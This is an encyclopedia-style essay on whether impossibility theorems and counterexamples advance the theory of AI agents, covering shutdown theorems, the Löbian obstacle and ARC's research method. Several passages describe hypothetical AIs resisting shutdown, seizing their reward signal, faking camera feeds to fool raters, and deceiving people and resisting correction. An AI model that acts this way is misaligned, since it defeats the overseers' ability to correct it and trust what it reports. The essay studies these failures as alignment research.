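# Impossibility theorems and negative results as progress in the theory of agents

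## What an impossibility theorem about agents says

In the theory of agents, an impossibility theorem is a proof that no object of a given kind meets every requirement on a given list. The objects are usually agents, or methods for building or judging them. The requirements are properties that designers want, such as that an agent accept shutdown or trust a successor like itself. Other negative results include counterexamples, refuted claims of optimality, and proofs that some body of data cannot settle a question. Several of the field's best-known results are negative, and people disagree about their value.

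### Agents, policies, utilities and priors

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the standard model in its opening pages. At each step, the agent sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. Each action may depend on the history, which consists of all earlier actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after each possible history. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. A prior is the set of probabilities that the agent gives to possible worlds before it has seen any evidence.

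Suppose a delivery robot has to get across a river. The bridge takes 10 minutes if it is open, but if it is shut the robot must turn back, and the whole trip takes 50. The ferry always takes 25. Let the utility be minus the number of minutes, and let the prior put 0.7 on the bridge being open. Heading straight for the bridge then costs 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 minutes on average, which beats the ferry. A third policy does better still. If a two-minute detour leads to a sign that shows whether the bridge is open, the robot can read the sign first and then take the quicker route, for an average of 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 27 = 16.5 minutes. In general, an agent of this type follows the policy π with the highest expected utility,

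$$V(\pi)=\sum_{e} P(e)\,U(\pi,e),$$

where *e* runs over the possible environments, *P(e)* is the prior probability of each, and *U(π,e)* is the utility of following π there. The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an agent whose prior covers every environment that a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI itself.

The usual justification for studying ideal agents that nobody can run comes from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the entire tree of legal moves. The tree is finite but far too big for any real machine to search, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Still, Shannon knew what the work consisted of. The entry *unbounded analysis* on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, concludes that anyone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited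 computing power certainly cannot solve it with less. Negative results about ideal agents are interesting because more computing power would not overcome them.

However, a theorem about an ideal agent carries over to a real one only if the real one satisfies the theorem's assumptions. According to the same entry, a difficulty for agents that reason by logical proof might be an artefact of the logic, and might vanish for agents that reason with probabilities. *Embedded Agency* objects more generally that the standard model places the agent outside its world, like someone playing a video game, whereas a real agent is part of its world, smaller than it, and made of parts that can break or change.

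### Three voters and a cycle

The parts of an impossibility theorem are easy to see in a voting example. Three people rank the options A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. If the majority decides between two options at a time, A beats B because the first and third voters prefer it, B beats C because the first and second do, and C beats A because the second and third do. The group's preferences form a cycle, so whichever option it picks, a majority prefers another.

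The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes the theorem that follows from it. With at least three voters and three options, there are some combinations of individual rankings for which majority voting on pairs produces no group ranking.

The philosopher Radin Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, breaks results of this sort into five parts. Dardashti writes about physics, where "no-go theorem" is the usual name, but the scheme fits the voters well enough:

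- The goal, G, is what somebody hopes to achieve. Here it is a procedure that settles every pair of options by majority.
- The substantive assumptions, P ("physical" ones in Dardashti's version), are claims about the things under study. Here there are at least three voters and three options, and voters may rank the options in any order they like.
- The mathematical structure, M, represents those assumptions. Here it is the ranking, which records each voter's order of preference and nothing about strength of feeling.
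- The framework, F, is the setting in which one poses the question. Here one holds the people and the options fixed, and looks for a function from every possible list of individual rankings to a group preference.
- The background requirements, B, are things that everyone expected to keep. Here, the group's preferences must not run in a circle.

A no-go result, on Dardashti's definition, is an inconsistency between something that follows from the theorem's assumptions (P, M and F) and its requirements (G or B). In the voting case, majority voting achieves the goal, G, because it settles every pair, but it violates the background requirement, B, that there be no cycles. Someone who included "no cycles" in the goal instead would sort the parts differently and reach the same contradiction.

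At least one of the five must be rejected, and the proof doesn't determine which. Dardashti writes this conclusion as ¬G ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬M, but asks readers to treat it more as a list of routes to explore than as strict logic, because changing one part usually affects the others.

The three voters can take any of the routes. They can give up the goal and award points instead, two for a first place and one for a second. Each option then scores three, and the resulting three-way tie counts as a ranking. They can also weaken the assumption that any ranking may turn up. Duncan Black showed that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting works if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from a favourite. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2014) leaves it as an exercise to check that the three rankings fit no such line. They fit none because a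 voter of Black's kind never ranks the middle option last, and each of A, B and C is some voter's last choice. Finally, the voters can change the mathematical structure by giving grades instead of rankings, but the group is then comparing grades and has more or less dropped majority voting on pairs as well.

The framework is harder to reject. The economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson asked only for an ordering that suits people's actual preferences, regardless of what those preferences might have been, but this doesn't help if the actual preferences are these three. The group can also accept the cycle and vote in rounds, but then whoever sets the order of the rounds chooses the winner. If A faces B first and the winner then faces C, the group elects C, but if A faces C first and the winner then faces B, it elects B.

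Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 is a more general result of the same kind. Arrow considered not just majority voting but any procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking. He proved that with three or more options, no such procedure can handle every combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid having a dictator, and compare two options only by how people rank those two. Readers who accept the proof still disagree about what it implies. Some follow the political scientist William Riker and conclude that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that nobody should have demanded all the conditions, which Arrow himself called value judgments. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, treats the conditions as options for a designer and the choice of which one to relax as the real research question.

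### Five kinds of negative result

The voting theorem proves an impossibility only under certain assumptions. So does the theorem that nobody can double the cube (construct the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given one) with compass and straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that any length one can construct with those tools, starting from a segment of length 1, is a root of an unfactorable polynomial whose degree is a power of 2. The side of the doubled cube is a root of *x*³ − 2, whose degree is 3. But a 2013 post on the blog *Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP*, also titled *No-Go Theorems*, points out that a single mark on the ruler makes the construction possible, so the impossibility depends on the assumption that the straightedge is unmarked. Theorems about shutdown, and about trust in a successor, are also impossibility results that depend on their assumptions.

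Refuting a claim of optimality takes less, because one counterexample is enough. Suppose someone claims that reading the sign first is the robot's best policy whatever the state of the bridge. If the bridge is open, going straight there takes 10 minutes and reading the sign first takes 12, so the claim is false. The policy is still the best on average under the robot's prior. An optimality claim about AIXI has been refuted in a similar way.

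A proof that data cannot identify the answer shows that two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. Suppose the sign is gone and the robot always takes the ferry. Its prior may put only 0.6 on the bridge being open, so that it expects the bridge to take 26 minutes on average, against 25 for the ferry. Or its prior may still be 0.7, but its utility function counts any trip by the bridge as five minutes worse than it is, which brings the average to 27. An observer who sees only the robot's choices cannot tell these apart, however many crossings they watch. The theorems about inferring values from behaviour are more elaborate versions of this argument.

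A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program. The standard example, from Alan Turing's 1936 work, is whether a given program ever halts. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. We could then write a program P that runs H on P's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping if H predicts that P halts and halting if H predicts that P loops. H would be wrong about P, so H cannot exist. Undecidability doesn't prevent us from proving that individual programs halt, and many obviously do.

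A lower bound is a proof that a task requires at least a given amount of time, data or communication. Nancy Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, counts lower bounds among impossibility results and describes an early one by Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard. Two processes take turns with one resource and communicate only through a shared variable. Cremers and Hibbard had a scheme for sharing the resource fairly in which the variable could hold three values, and they proved that two values are too few. With only two, the variable must hold the same value in some two situations in which one process should act differently, such as when the other process is using the resource and when it is idle. The first process cannot distinguish these situations, so it does the same thing in both, which is wrong in one of them.

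### Impossible and merely unsolved

An impossibility theorem proves that something can't be done, which is different from nobody having done it yet. Quanta Magazine's *When Math Gets Impossibly Hard* also distinguishes the mathematically impossible from the wildly improbable, like two shuffled decks ending up in the same order, and from the impractical, like copying out the Library of Congress by hand. Geometers failed to double the cube for more than 2,000 years, but nobody knew it was impossible until Wantzel proved it with a page of algebra.

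Attempts to prove impossibility can also fail because the claim is false. Lynch, Mike Fischer and Jim Burns extended the shared-variable problem to *n* processes. They had a lower bound of *n*/2 values, under a technical assumption, and tried to raise it to *n* because it seemed very unlikely that the processes could share fairly without enough values to record each one's presence. Their proofs kept failing, and when they worked out why, they found an algorithm that needs only about *n*/2 values. Lynch reports that her hunches about how such questions would turn out had been wrong about half the time.

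Lynch observes that one can design algorithms without a formal model but cannot prove an impossibility without one. In 1836, for example, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, must have a person hidden inside it. He also claimed, wrongly, that no arrangement of wheels and gears could ever play chess. He thought this second claim was open to "mathematical demonstration, a priori", but there was not yet an exact account of what a machine can do, so he had no basis for a proof. Much of *Embedded Agency* is about unsolved problems, such as how an agent that can predict its own behaviour should reason about the actions it will not take. The paper lists these problems as open, which is not evidence that they have no solution.

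### What would count as progress

Whether results of these kinds count as progress depends on what progress is, and philosophers of science have several answers. Finnur Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* compares four, on which science progresses when theories come closer to the truth, when they solve more problems, when knowledge accumulates, or when understanding grows.

If progress is knowledge gained, as Alexander Bird holds, any correct and non-trivial new theorem qualifies. This is a low bar, because scientists can gain knowledge without understanding anything better. In Dellsén's example, they could learn that births outside Berlin's hospitals correlate with the number of storks around the city. Larry Laudan measures progress by problems solved, by the standards of the researchers' own tradition. Wantzel's proof meets this measure well, since it closed a question that mathematicians had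 cared about since antiquity. Laudan's account also allows for progress when a field decides that one of its problems was never a real one, though this may not satisfy an engineer who needed the thing shown to be impossible.

An impossibility theorem can also be progress in a third sense, by narrowing the search. This sense is not on Dellsén's list, though it has something in common with understanding. The blog post *No-Go Theorems* advises avoiding every approach that the theorem covers, which at least leaves you a chance of success. Lynch says that most systems developers will carry on even after seeing a proof that their aim is impossible, often because they can settle for something that works with high enough probability. The proof may at least make them clearer about what their system does.

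Every sound new theorem passes Bird's test, so the dispute over negative results about agents has to be about the other two tests. These depend on whether anybody had the problem that the theorem closes, and whether anybody would otherwise have spent time on the approaches it rules out.

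## The case that negative results are progress

In some fields, hardly anybody disputes the value of negative results. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, expects a theory of her subject to support proofs of impossibility as well as proofs that algorithms are correct. Negative results have needed more defending in the theory of agents, where there are four separate arguments for them. A negative result can expose an unnoticed assumption, narrow the search for designs, turn a vague worry into a problem precise enough that an attempt to solve it can fail, or spare other people a dead end. Each argument could be right even if the others were wrong, because each implies something different about what researchers will do once they have the theorem.

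### Assumptions nobody had noticed

The first argument comes from the philosophy of mathematics. Imre Lakatos made it in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), a study of how mathematicians respond to counterexamples, and Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, goes through one of the cases. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had announced, with a proof, that whenever a sequence of continuous functions converges, its limit is continuous too. Niels Henrik Abel noted an exception:

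$$\sin x-\tfrac12\sin 2x+\tfrac13\sin 3x-\dots$$

The sum of any finite number of terms is an unbroken curve. But the infinite sum is the straight line *x*/2 until *x* reaches π, where it jumps from π/2 down to −π/2.

Abel's response was to state such theorems only for functions that one can write as power series. This was safe, but it left out many functions for which Cauchy's theorem holds. Philipp Seidel instead went back to the proof to find out what had gone wrong. In modern notation, the proof compares the limit *f* with one of the functions *fₙ* in the sequence:

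$$|f(x+h)-f(x)|\le|f(x+h)-f_n(x+h)|+|f_n(x+h)-f_n(x)|+|f_n(x)-f(x)|$$

The middle term is small when *h* is small, because *fₙ* is continuous. The outer terms are small when *n* is large, but one has to choose *n* before letting *h* shrink. Near Abel's jump no single *n* works, because the sum needs more and more terms as *x* gets closer to π. Cauchy had assumed, without noticing, that one *n* would work everywhere. Mathematicians now call this condition uniform convergence, and adding it makes the theorem true.

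Lakatos called such an unstated condition a hidden lemma. The counterexample shows that there is one, and the place to look for it is the proof. Abel had the counterexample but had not found the lemma, so he gave up more than he needed to.

Other counterexamples show that a conjecture covers too little. Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces) is that vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2, as for a cube (8 − 12 + 6). For a square picture frame with mitred corners, the result is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A mathematician can exclude picture frames or look for a formula that covers both solids, which is 2 − 2*g* for a solid with *g* tunnels. Currie worries that we have no way to tell when to stop stretching a concept like this. One could even classify continuous functions as polyhedra and look for their edges. His best criterion is that worthwhile stretching leads to interesting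 new conjectures, but he admits that this is hardly satisfactory.

Anyone who defends a theorem about agents in this way has to do more than show that some type of agent fails. The defender must name the lemma, the assumption responsible for the failure, and show that people had been relying on it without realizing it. The defender must then improve on Abel's approach, which would be to study only the agents for which the problem never comes up.

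### A shorter list of designs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the second argument in *The Shutdown Problem*. He proves three theorems suggesting that useful agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often interfere with their own shutdown button, and he thinks the theorems are valuable because they guide the search for a solution. He calls this kind of work "constructive decision theory", the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how to make ones that do.

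As with the three voters, the requirements conflict, so an agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley extends this to people who aren't certain what they have built. They can be no more confident that the agent won't interfere than they are that it violates some condition. A designer who is 90% sure that an agent meets every condition can be at most 10% sure that it will leave the button alone. Adjusting the agent's goals is therefore wasted effort if all the conditions still hold.

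Thornley then proposes asking, for each condition, whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would help keep the agent open to shutdown. On a first look, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. Patience is one candidate for violation. An agent that cares little about later rewards has less reason to give up rewards now to avoid being switched off later, but patience is also a large part of what makes an agent useful.

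At this stage, the theorems therefore give designers a list of conditions to try violating, but no solution has yet been found by violating any of them. If a theorem would still hold without one of its conditions, designers gain nothing by violating that condition. Thornley's argument also requires that violating at least one of the conditions would let designers keep both usefulness and control over shutdown. If none did, the theorems would have shown that designers must give up some of one or the other. That would be worth knowing, but Thornley offers the theorems as a guide to avoiding that tradeoff.

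### A problem one can fail at

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends negative results at an earlier stage of research, when people suspect a difficulty but cannot say exactly what it is. In 2013 he and Marcello Herreshoff released a draft paper on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of successors much like themselves. The most straightforward way to build such an agent from formal logic runs into the Löbian obstacle, which is roughly that the agent cannot fully trust a successor that reasons as it does. In the announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), and the discussion below it, Yudkowsky claimed that "being able to state crisp difficulties to work on is itself rare and valuable". When a difficulty is crisp, a researcher can tell whether a proof goes through, whereas it is much easier to believe mistakenly that a verbal argument has succeeded. Yudkowsky did not claim that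 the obstacle would stop anyone from building AI, or that a realistic AI would work like the agents in the paper.

Yudkowsky used the paper itself as an example. It gives partial ways around the obstacle for agents that use logic, and describes two further problems that it does not solve, one for agents that reason with probabilities and one for agents with limited computing power. Yudkowsky thought that readers could not have grasped these as definite problems without the earlier chapters. He said that a list of five important properties that the tiling design lacks would be significant progress and would make the work fully worthwhile.

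He gave AIXI the same kind of credit. Because Hutter had specified AIXI exactly, critics could say precisely what they disliked about it. It would seize control of its own reward signal, it could have preferences only about its sensory input and not about the world outside, and it could not represent that an anvil dropped on its hardware would end its calculations. According to *unbounded analysis*, the exact specification also meant that nobody could answer such criticisms by saying they had meant something else.

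Larry Laudan's account of progress fits this argument less well than one might expect. Laudan counted conceptual problems, such as inconsistencies within a theory, alongside empirical ones, and he weighed the problems a theory solves against the anomalies and conceptual problems it creates. By that standard, the objections to AIXI count against it, and stating them more clearly solves nothing by itself. They contribute to progress when someone produces a theory that avoids them. Yudkowsky counts the clear statement of a problem as progress before this has happened. Someone who shares Laudan's view would count it only provisionally, on the expectation that a later theory will solve the problem.

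### What the chess comparison supports

The main support for Yudkowsky's position is a comparison with chess, where Shannon described a method for perfect play that no computer could run, well before Deep Blue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, used the comparison to choose problems. *MIRI's Approach* asks what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler.

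One of its examples is a computer the size of Jupiter with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. Researchers knew how to use unlimited computing power to get a high score out of an indestructible box. The machine treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box and discards those that conflict with its observations. It then takes the actions that the remaining programs predict will score best, giving more weight to simpler programs. But these hypotheses predict only what the machine will observe. To make diamond, the machine would have to look inside a hypothesis and find the carbon atoms. MIRI knew of no way to write a program that could do this, even for the Jupiter-sized computer, which suggests that what's missing is an idea rather than speed.

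The comparison supports working on idealised problems and gives a reason to expect the resulting concepts to be useful. Deep Blue's designers needed the idea of a game tree, although the program did not search the whole tree. MIRI makes the same point about probability theory, which helps people build learning systems even though nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner.

Its support for impossibility theorems is much weaker, because the chess story doesn't contain one. The only impossibility claim in the story is Poe's, and Shannon's method refuted it, so the progress came from a positive result.

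An ideal solution does not always lead towards a practical one. With unlimited computing power, one can sort 20 names by generating all of the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders and stopping at the alphabetical one. This method does not help anyone discover merge sort, which splits the list in two, sorts each half and merges them, and needs fewer than 100 comparisons.

The ideal and the practical chess programs at least play the same game, but simplifying a problem about agents may remove the difficulty itself. *unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent that checks its successor by simulating it exactly. This is easy to describe, but each agent would have to be larger than its successor, so the generations would keep shrinking, and the design wouldn't show how an agent can trust a successor that it can't simulate. The entry suggests being suspicious when a paper of this kind is too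 easy to write. A simplification can also add a difficulty that the real problem doesn't have. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the simple version keeping the part of the problem that matters. He granted that he couldn't be certain the chess analogy held for self-modifying AI, and critics such as Jacob Steinhardt doubted that it did.

### Whole families of algorithms

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made the search for counterexamples into a routine. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes how he proposes an algorithm for training an AI, looks for any plausible story in which the AI ends up deceiving people and resisting correction, and changes the algorithm to address that story. He works through three rounds of this process.

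In the first, an AI predicts what its cameras will show if it follows various plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do and finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows a fiction more attractive than any real future.

The second round gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters would miss. But the AI may have learned to predict events that no camera records, such as what code is running on a distant computer, and its method of prediction may be too complex to split into pieces that the assistants can check. Christiano meant this story to count against a whole family of proposals, including debate between AIs and recursive reward modelling, in which AIs help people to evaluate other AIs. It is the strongest example of the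 fourth argument, that one counterexample can spare several groups of researchers from having to find the same flaw separately.

The third proposal is to search only for models of the world that a person can understand. Christiano imagined an AI that simulates everything down to the atoms and reads its predictions off the simulated computer. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer. He repaired it by making the model less detailed but still alien to us, and concluded that the proposal probably fails. If the repair had not worked, he would have been about to abandon a sound idea because of an impossible counterexample.

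This is the risk in Christiano's method, since his stories have to be plausible but not proven. He thinks this is normal in a young field. Early cryptographers also told stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually reached exact definitions of security. Christiano wants an algorithm that works in the worst case and doesn't claim that every failure he describes will happen, so a proposal he rejects may still suit somebody who wants one that usually works. He gave a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story of failure. If every algorithm failed, he hoped to combine the stories into an account of why the task is impossible, which he called a second kind of "victory condition". Such an account might show what further assumptions about the world any working method would need.

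ARC's next results were mostly negative. Its first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, is about getting an AI to report what it knows. ARC described the main contribution as a range of possible approaches and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems hard. When ARC offered prizes for new ideas in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it could still describe, for every training strategy it had thought of, a case where that strategy would fail.

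A later negative argument did change ARC's plans. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone could scramble an AI's weights this way, studying the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives this as the reason for watching the AI during training and recording each structure as it forms. The argument depends on such obfuscation being possible, but if it holds, it rules out one method and indicates what information a better one would need.

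### Productive mistakes

Steering researchers away from approaches that will fail has a cost if some of those failures would have been useful. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), by the alignment researcher Adam Shimi, defends the field's progress but also gives reasons to take this cost seriously. Shimi wouldn't have bet on any alignment proposal of the time, but thought the field was advancing anyway, because research usually advances through ideas that are wrong in useful ways. Copernicus's system, for example, did not at first predict the positions of the planets as well as Ptolemy's. The mathematician Goro Shimura envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction", and their conjecture later led to the proof of Fermat's last theorem. Shimi also argues that complexity theory has gained more from studying why its problems are hard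 than from waiting for clean solutions.

Shimi treats ARC's report in the same spirit, disagreeing with how it states the problem and with each proposed solution, but crediting it with making other people either attempt a solution or explain why there can't be one. Shimi looks for the useful parts of a failed proposal. Christiano also goes back to old failures when he designs a new algorithm, but his rule is to reject a proposal as soon as he has a plausible story against it. Someone applying that rule to Copernicus's system would soon have rejected it because of its early predictions.

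The weakness of Shimi's case is that it relies on historical mistakes we already know turned out well. Shimi expects most new attempts to be garbage, and nobody has counted the wrong ideas that led nowhere. The argument supports a particular negative result only if some part of that result appears in later work, preferably by people who rejected the original model.

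## The charge that the theorems refute models nobody would build

The strawman charge is the objection that a negative result refutes a formal model that nobody would build or defend. Someone who rejects a theorem's model usually has little use for the theorem. The Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor comes from Löb's theorem, which implies that no consistent, sufficiently strong formal system can prove that everything it proves is true. The obstacle attracted the strawman charge early because it concerns agents that act only on what they can prove, and hardly any AI system chooses its actions by proving theorems.

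The fullest early exchange about this charge took place online in 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had argued that theorists often leave important questions untouched for decades, and that this helped to explain why MIRI was finding new results so easily. Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student who worked on machine learning and program verification, thought the results came easily because nobody else was studying those questions. He compared MIRI's work on a form of decision theory it had invented to his high school hobby of making up mathematical objects and studying their properties.

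### An agent that checks its replacement

Steinhardt gave two reasons for doubting that the obstacle would matter in practice. The first was that people seem able to predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument that AIs would be different. The second was that computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs, even though the general problem is undecidable. Another participant, who worked on the semantics of programming languages, objected that undecidability is a constant nuisance in that field. Researchers design algorithms, and even whole languages, in which the undecidable questions can't come up, and they give up on analysing other programs. This corrects Steinhardt's claim that the problem rarely appears, but it supports his view that people can work around it.

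He gave an example of how an agent might do so. The agent is a program with a record of the state of the world, a number for utility, and a procedure that chooses actions. Before replacing the procedure with a new one, the agent must verify some condition, such as that from some step *N* onwards the new procedure always has the higher utility:

$$\exists N\ \forall n>N:\quad u_{\text{new}}(n)>u_{\text{old}}(n)$$

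Steinhardt suspected that no algorithm could check this for every possible replacement. Benja Fallenstein, who had worked on the obstacle at MIRI's workshops, proved it with an argument much like Turing's for the halting problem. The proof uses a replacement that runs the checker on itself. This replacement behaves like the old procedure if the checker accepts it, and otherwise like some procedure that meets the condition.

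But the agent can propose only replacements that are easy to check. Steinhardt made them easy to check by dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces. A simpler condition than his is that the delivery robot must never run out of power. Its battery can hold any charge from 0 to 100%. Under the proposed procedure, the robot makes a delivery, using at most 15% of the battery's capacity, whenever the charge is above 20%, and otherwise recharges fully. We can divide the charges into "empty" (0%), "low" (above 0% and up to 20%) and "high" (above 20%), and draw an arrow from one piece to another if some charge in the first could lead to some charge in the second. A delivery that starts from a high charge leaves more than 5%, so it ends in high or low, and recharging leads from low to high. No arrow leads to empty, so checking three pieces is enough to show that the robot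 never runs out of power, whichever of the infinitely many high charges it starts with.

The method can reject a safe procedure. If every delivery used exactly 30%, a robot that started full would go from 100 to 70, 40 and 10, and then recharge. But the check fails because 25% also counts as high, and a delivery from there would empty the battery. Steinhardt thought this kind of limitation was acceptable, because similar techniques had worked extremely well on fairly complex systems. More generally, the agent could require a safety proof for every proposed replacement. It would then reject some safe replacements that it couldn't prove safe, but this didn't seem very restrictive to him.

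Steinhardt agreed with MIRI that an agent cannot approve a successor just by reasoning that the successor will do only what it has proved to be safe. But he thought MIRI was developing a whole subfield of logic to make this extremely naive strategy work, when it should have looked for a better one in the existing literature.

### The next generation

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work had started by demanding a proof for every change. She added that the work had nothing to do with getting around undecidability, and that anyone who thinks the halting problem makes program analysis impossible is misinformed. The difficulty is that we trust the first agent because we believe that whatever it proves is true, but Löb's theorem prevents that agent from drawing the same conclusion about a successor that relies on the same proof system.

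This doesn't matter for a battery controller, which never writes another controller, but it does if the replacement will choose replacements of its own. A predecessor far more capable than the first agent would build the millionth agent in such a chain, using design principles that the first agent doesn't understand, so nobody could draw the millionth agent's pieces and arrows in advance. The first agent would need a general argument that safe agents build only safe agents. Steinhardt's method checks a particular procedure in detail and does not supply that argument. He wasn't convinced that he would need to reason in this way, though, and he wanted to see a concrete case in which the obstacle caused trouble. Fallenstein said she couldn't give a case involving a real self-rewriting AI, because she couldn't describe any such AI.

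Christiano defended the problem without claiming that real agents would prove theorems. He agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of one of Christiano's results. But he pointed out that no formal framework yet captured reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people reason this way and there is a natural formal account of how, theorists are missing something.

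Elsewhere Christiano gave an example in which an agent can have $10 if it agrees to be destroyed. Declining makes sense only if the agent expects its later decisions to be worth more than $10, and an agent that cannot trust its own reasoning has no basis for expecting that. He thought that switching from proofs to probabilities weakens the impossibility proofs but does not by itself show how an agent could have this trust. Like Yudkowsky, he regarded the obstacle as a precise problem to start from, not as a danger in itself.

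This answers the charge that the problem is unreal, but Steinhardt had also questioned whether it was a sensible place to start. He argued that human reasoning seems so far from running into Löb's theorem that it is odd to start with logic. He denied arguing that a problem must be unimportant if humans can solve it. Christiano's reply doesn't settle whether to start with logic, because a theorist could look for the missing framework in statistics instead.

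### A billion changes

Fallenstein did not think that ordinary human reasoning runs into Löb's theorem either, but she doubted that such reasoning is reliable enough. In an interview a few months earlier, Muehlhauser's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), she had called the proof-based agent a toy model and said that any practical AI would have to reason with probabilities. But an AI that rewrites itself billions of times must have a very low chance of going wrong each time.

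Suppose it makes a billion changes, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. We should then expect about 1,000 corruptions, and the chance of avoiding all of them is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10^9}\approx e^{-1000}\approx 5\times 10^{-435}.$$

For a 99% chance of getting through all billion changes, the risk per change has to be about one in 100 billion, the figure Fallenstein gave. Nobody can establish such a low rate by experiment, because it depends on how the AI will behave once it is far more capable than anything its designers could simulate. The only way she knew to reach that confidence was a computer-checked formal proof.

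The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the errors are independent. If they all come from one shared flaw, such as a false axiom, a one-in-a-million risk per change is also a one-in-a-million risk overall. This is part of the appeal of proofs, because a billion theorems derived from the same axioms are together about as trustworthy as the axioms and the checker. The risk per change could also shrink over time. As another participant pointed out, risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to less than 2%, however many changes there are. But someone would then have to explain why each change should be so much safer than the last.

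Steinhardt suggested using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present one, and Fallenstein worked out a version. Let *X* measure the AI's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is an irreversible catastrophe, and suppose that no change lowers the expected value of *X*. Since *X* is never more than 1, the chance that *X* is above 0 at any later time is at least its expected value at that time, which is at least its present value. An AI that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, although individual changes may be risky.

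However, it can't take many such risks. A change with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe must, on average, raise *X* from 0.99 to about 0.995 when it goes well. A second such change, if it also goes well, brings *X* to about 0.99997 on average, leaving a total remaining risk of at most about 0.003%. So, as Fallenstein told Muehlhauser, most of the billion changes must still be extremely safe. She also thought that the martingale condition mostly restated the problem. Steinhardt replied that restating a problem can be valuable if it suggests new approaches, such as an agent that takes a risk only when it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. His reply is close to Yudkowsky's defence of the Löbian obstacle, although here the critic values the restatement.

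By the end of the exchange, the two had identified their main disagreement. Steinhardt took the existence of human reasoning as evidence that similar reasoning could be safe enough for self-modification without running into Löb's theorem. Fallenstein thought this unlikely, because people have never made changes on that scale. She said in the interview that people become environmentalists or stop being environmentalists, but they don't come to believe that all everyday tools must be triangular.

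Fallenstein's calculation also applies only to errors that nobody can reverse. She accepted that an AI might use less rigorous methods for tasks like image processing, where it could recover from a mistake, but not for the code that checks whether later versions keep its goals. If people could detect corrupted goals and restore an earlier version, the risk of error in that code would not need to be as low as one in 100 billion either.

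### The 2016 reviews

Three years later, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had eight academics and four technical advisers, including Christiano and Steinhardt, review what MIRI considered its best recent work. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains their opinions of the three finished papers.

The reviewers liked the paper on self-reference best. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had built a system for reasoning about a program that checks proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on for *n* layers. The system requires assuming that *n* nested "inaccessible cardinals" exist, which are infinities too large for the usual axioms of set theory to guarantee. The academic reviewer called the result an important milestone and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to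 begin such a project immediately. But nobody had yet applied it to a program that updates itself.

Both advisers who reviewed this paper doubted that the obstacle was real. One thought it would probably not arise for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence that people use, but added that anyone who considers the matter settled has probably not engaged seriously with the other side. The second expected future agents to rely mainly on heuristics and use logic only where it helps. Both accepted the quality of the mathematics but rejected the model, which is almost exactly the strawman charge.

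The paper on *inductive coherence* studies how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For example, we might give a probability of about 1/10 to the statement that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7. The paper's algorithm eventually satisfies certain conditions for doing this well, but it takes doubly exponential time. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ, reaching *n* = 10 takes about 10³⁰⁸ steps. One academic reviewer saw no reason why real decision-makers should satisfy those conditions, and pointed out that the paper gives no guarantee about the probabilities after a short time. An adviser noted that a system could meet the conditions and still be certain of something unproved, as long as it would correct this later. The adviser also thought that studying a real system, such as the Go program AlphaGo, would easily yield stronger results.

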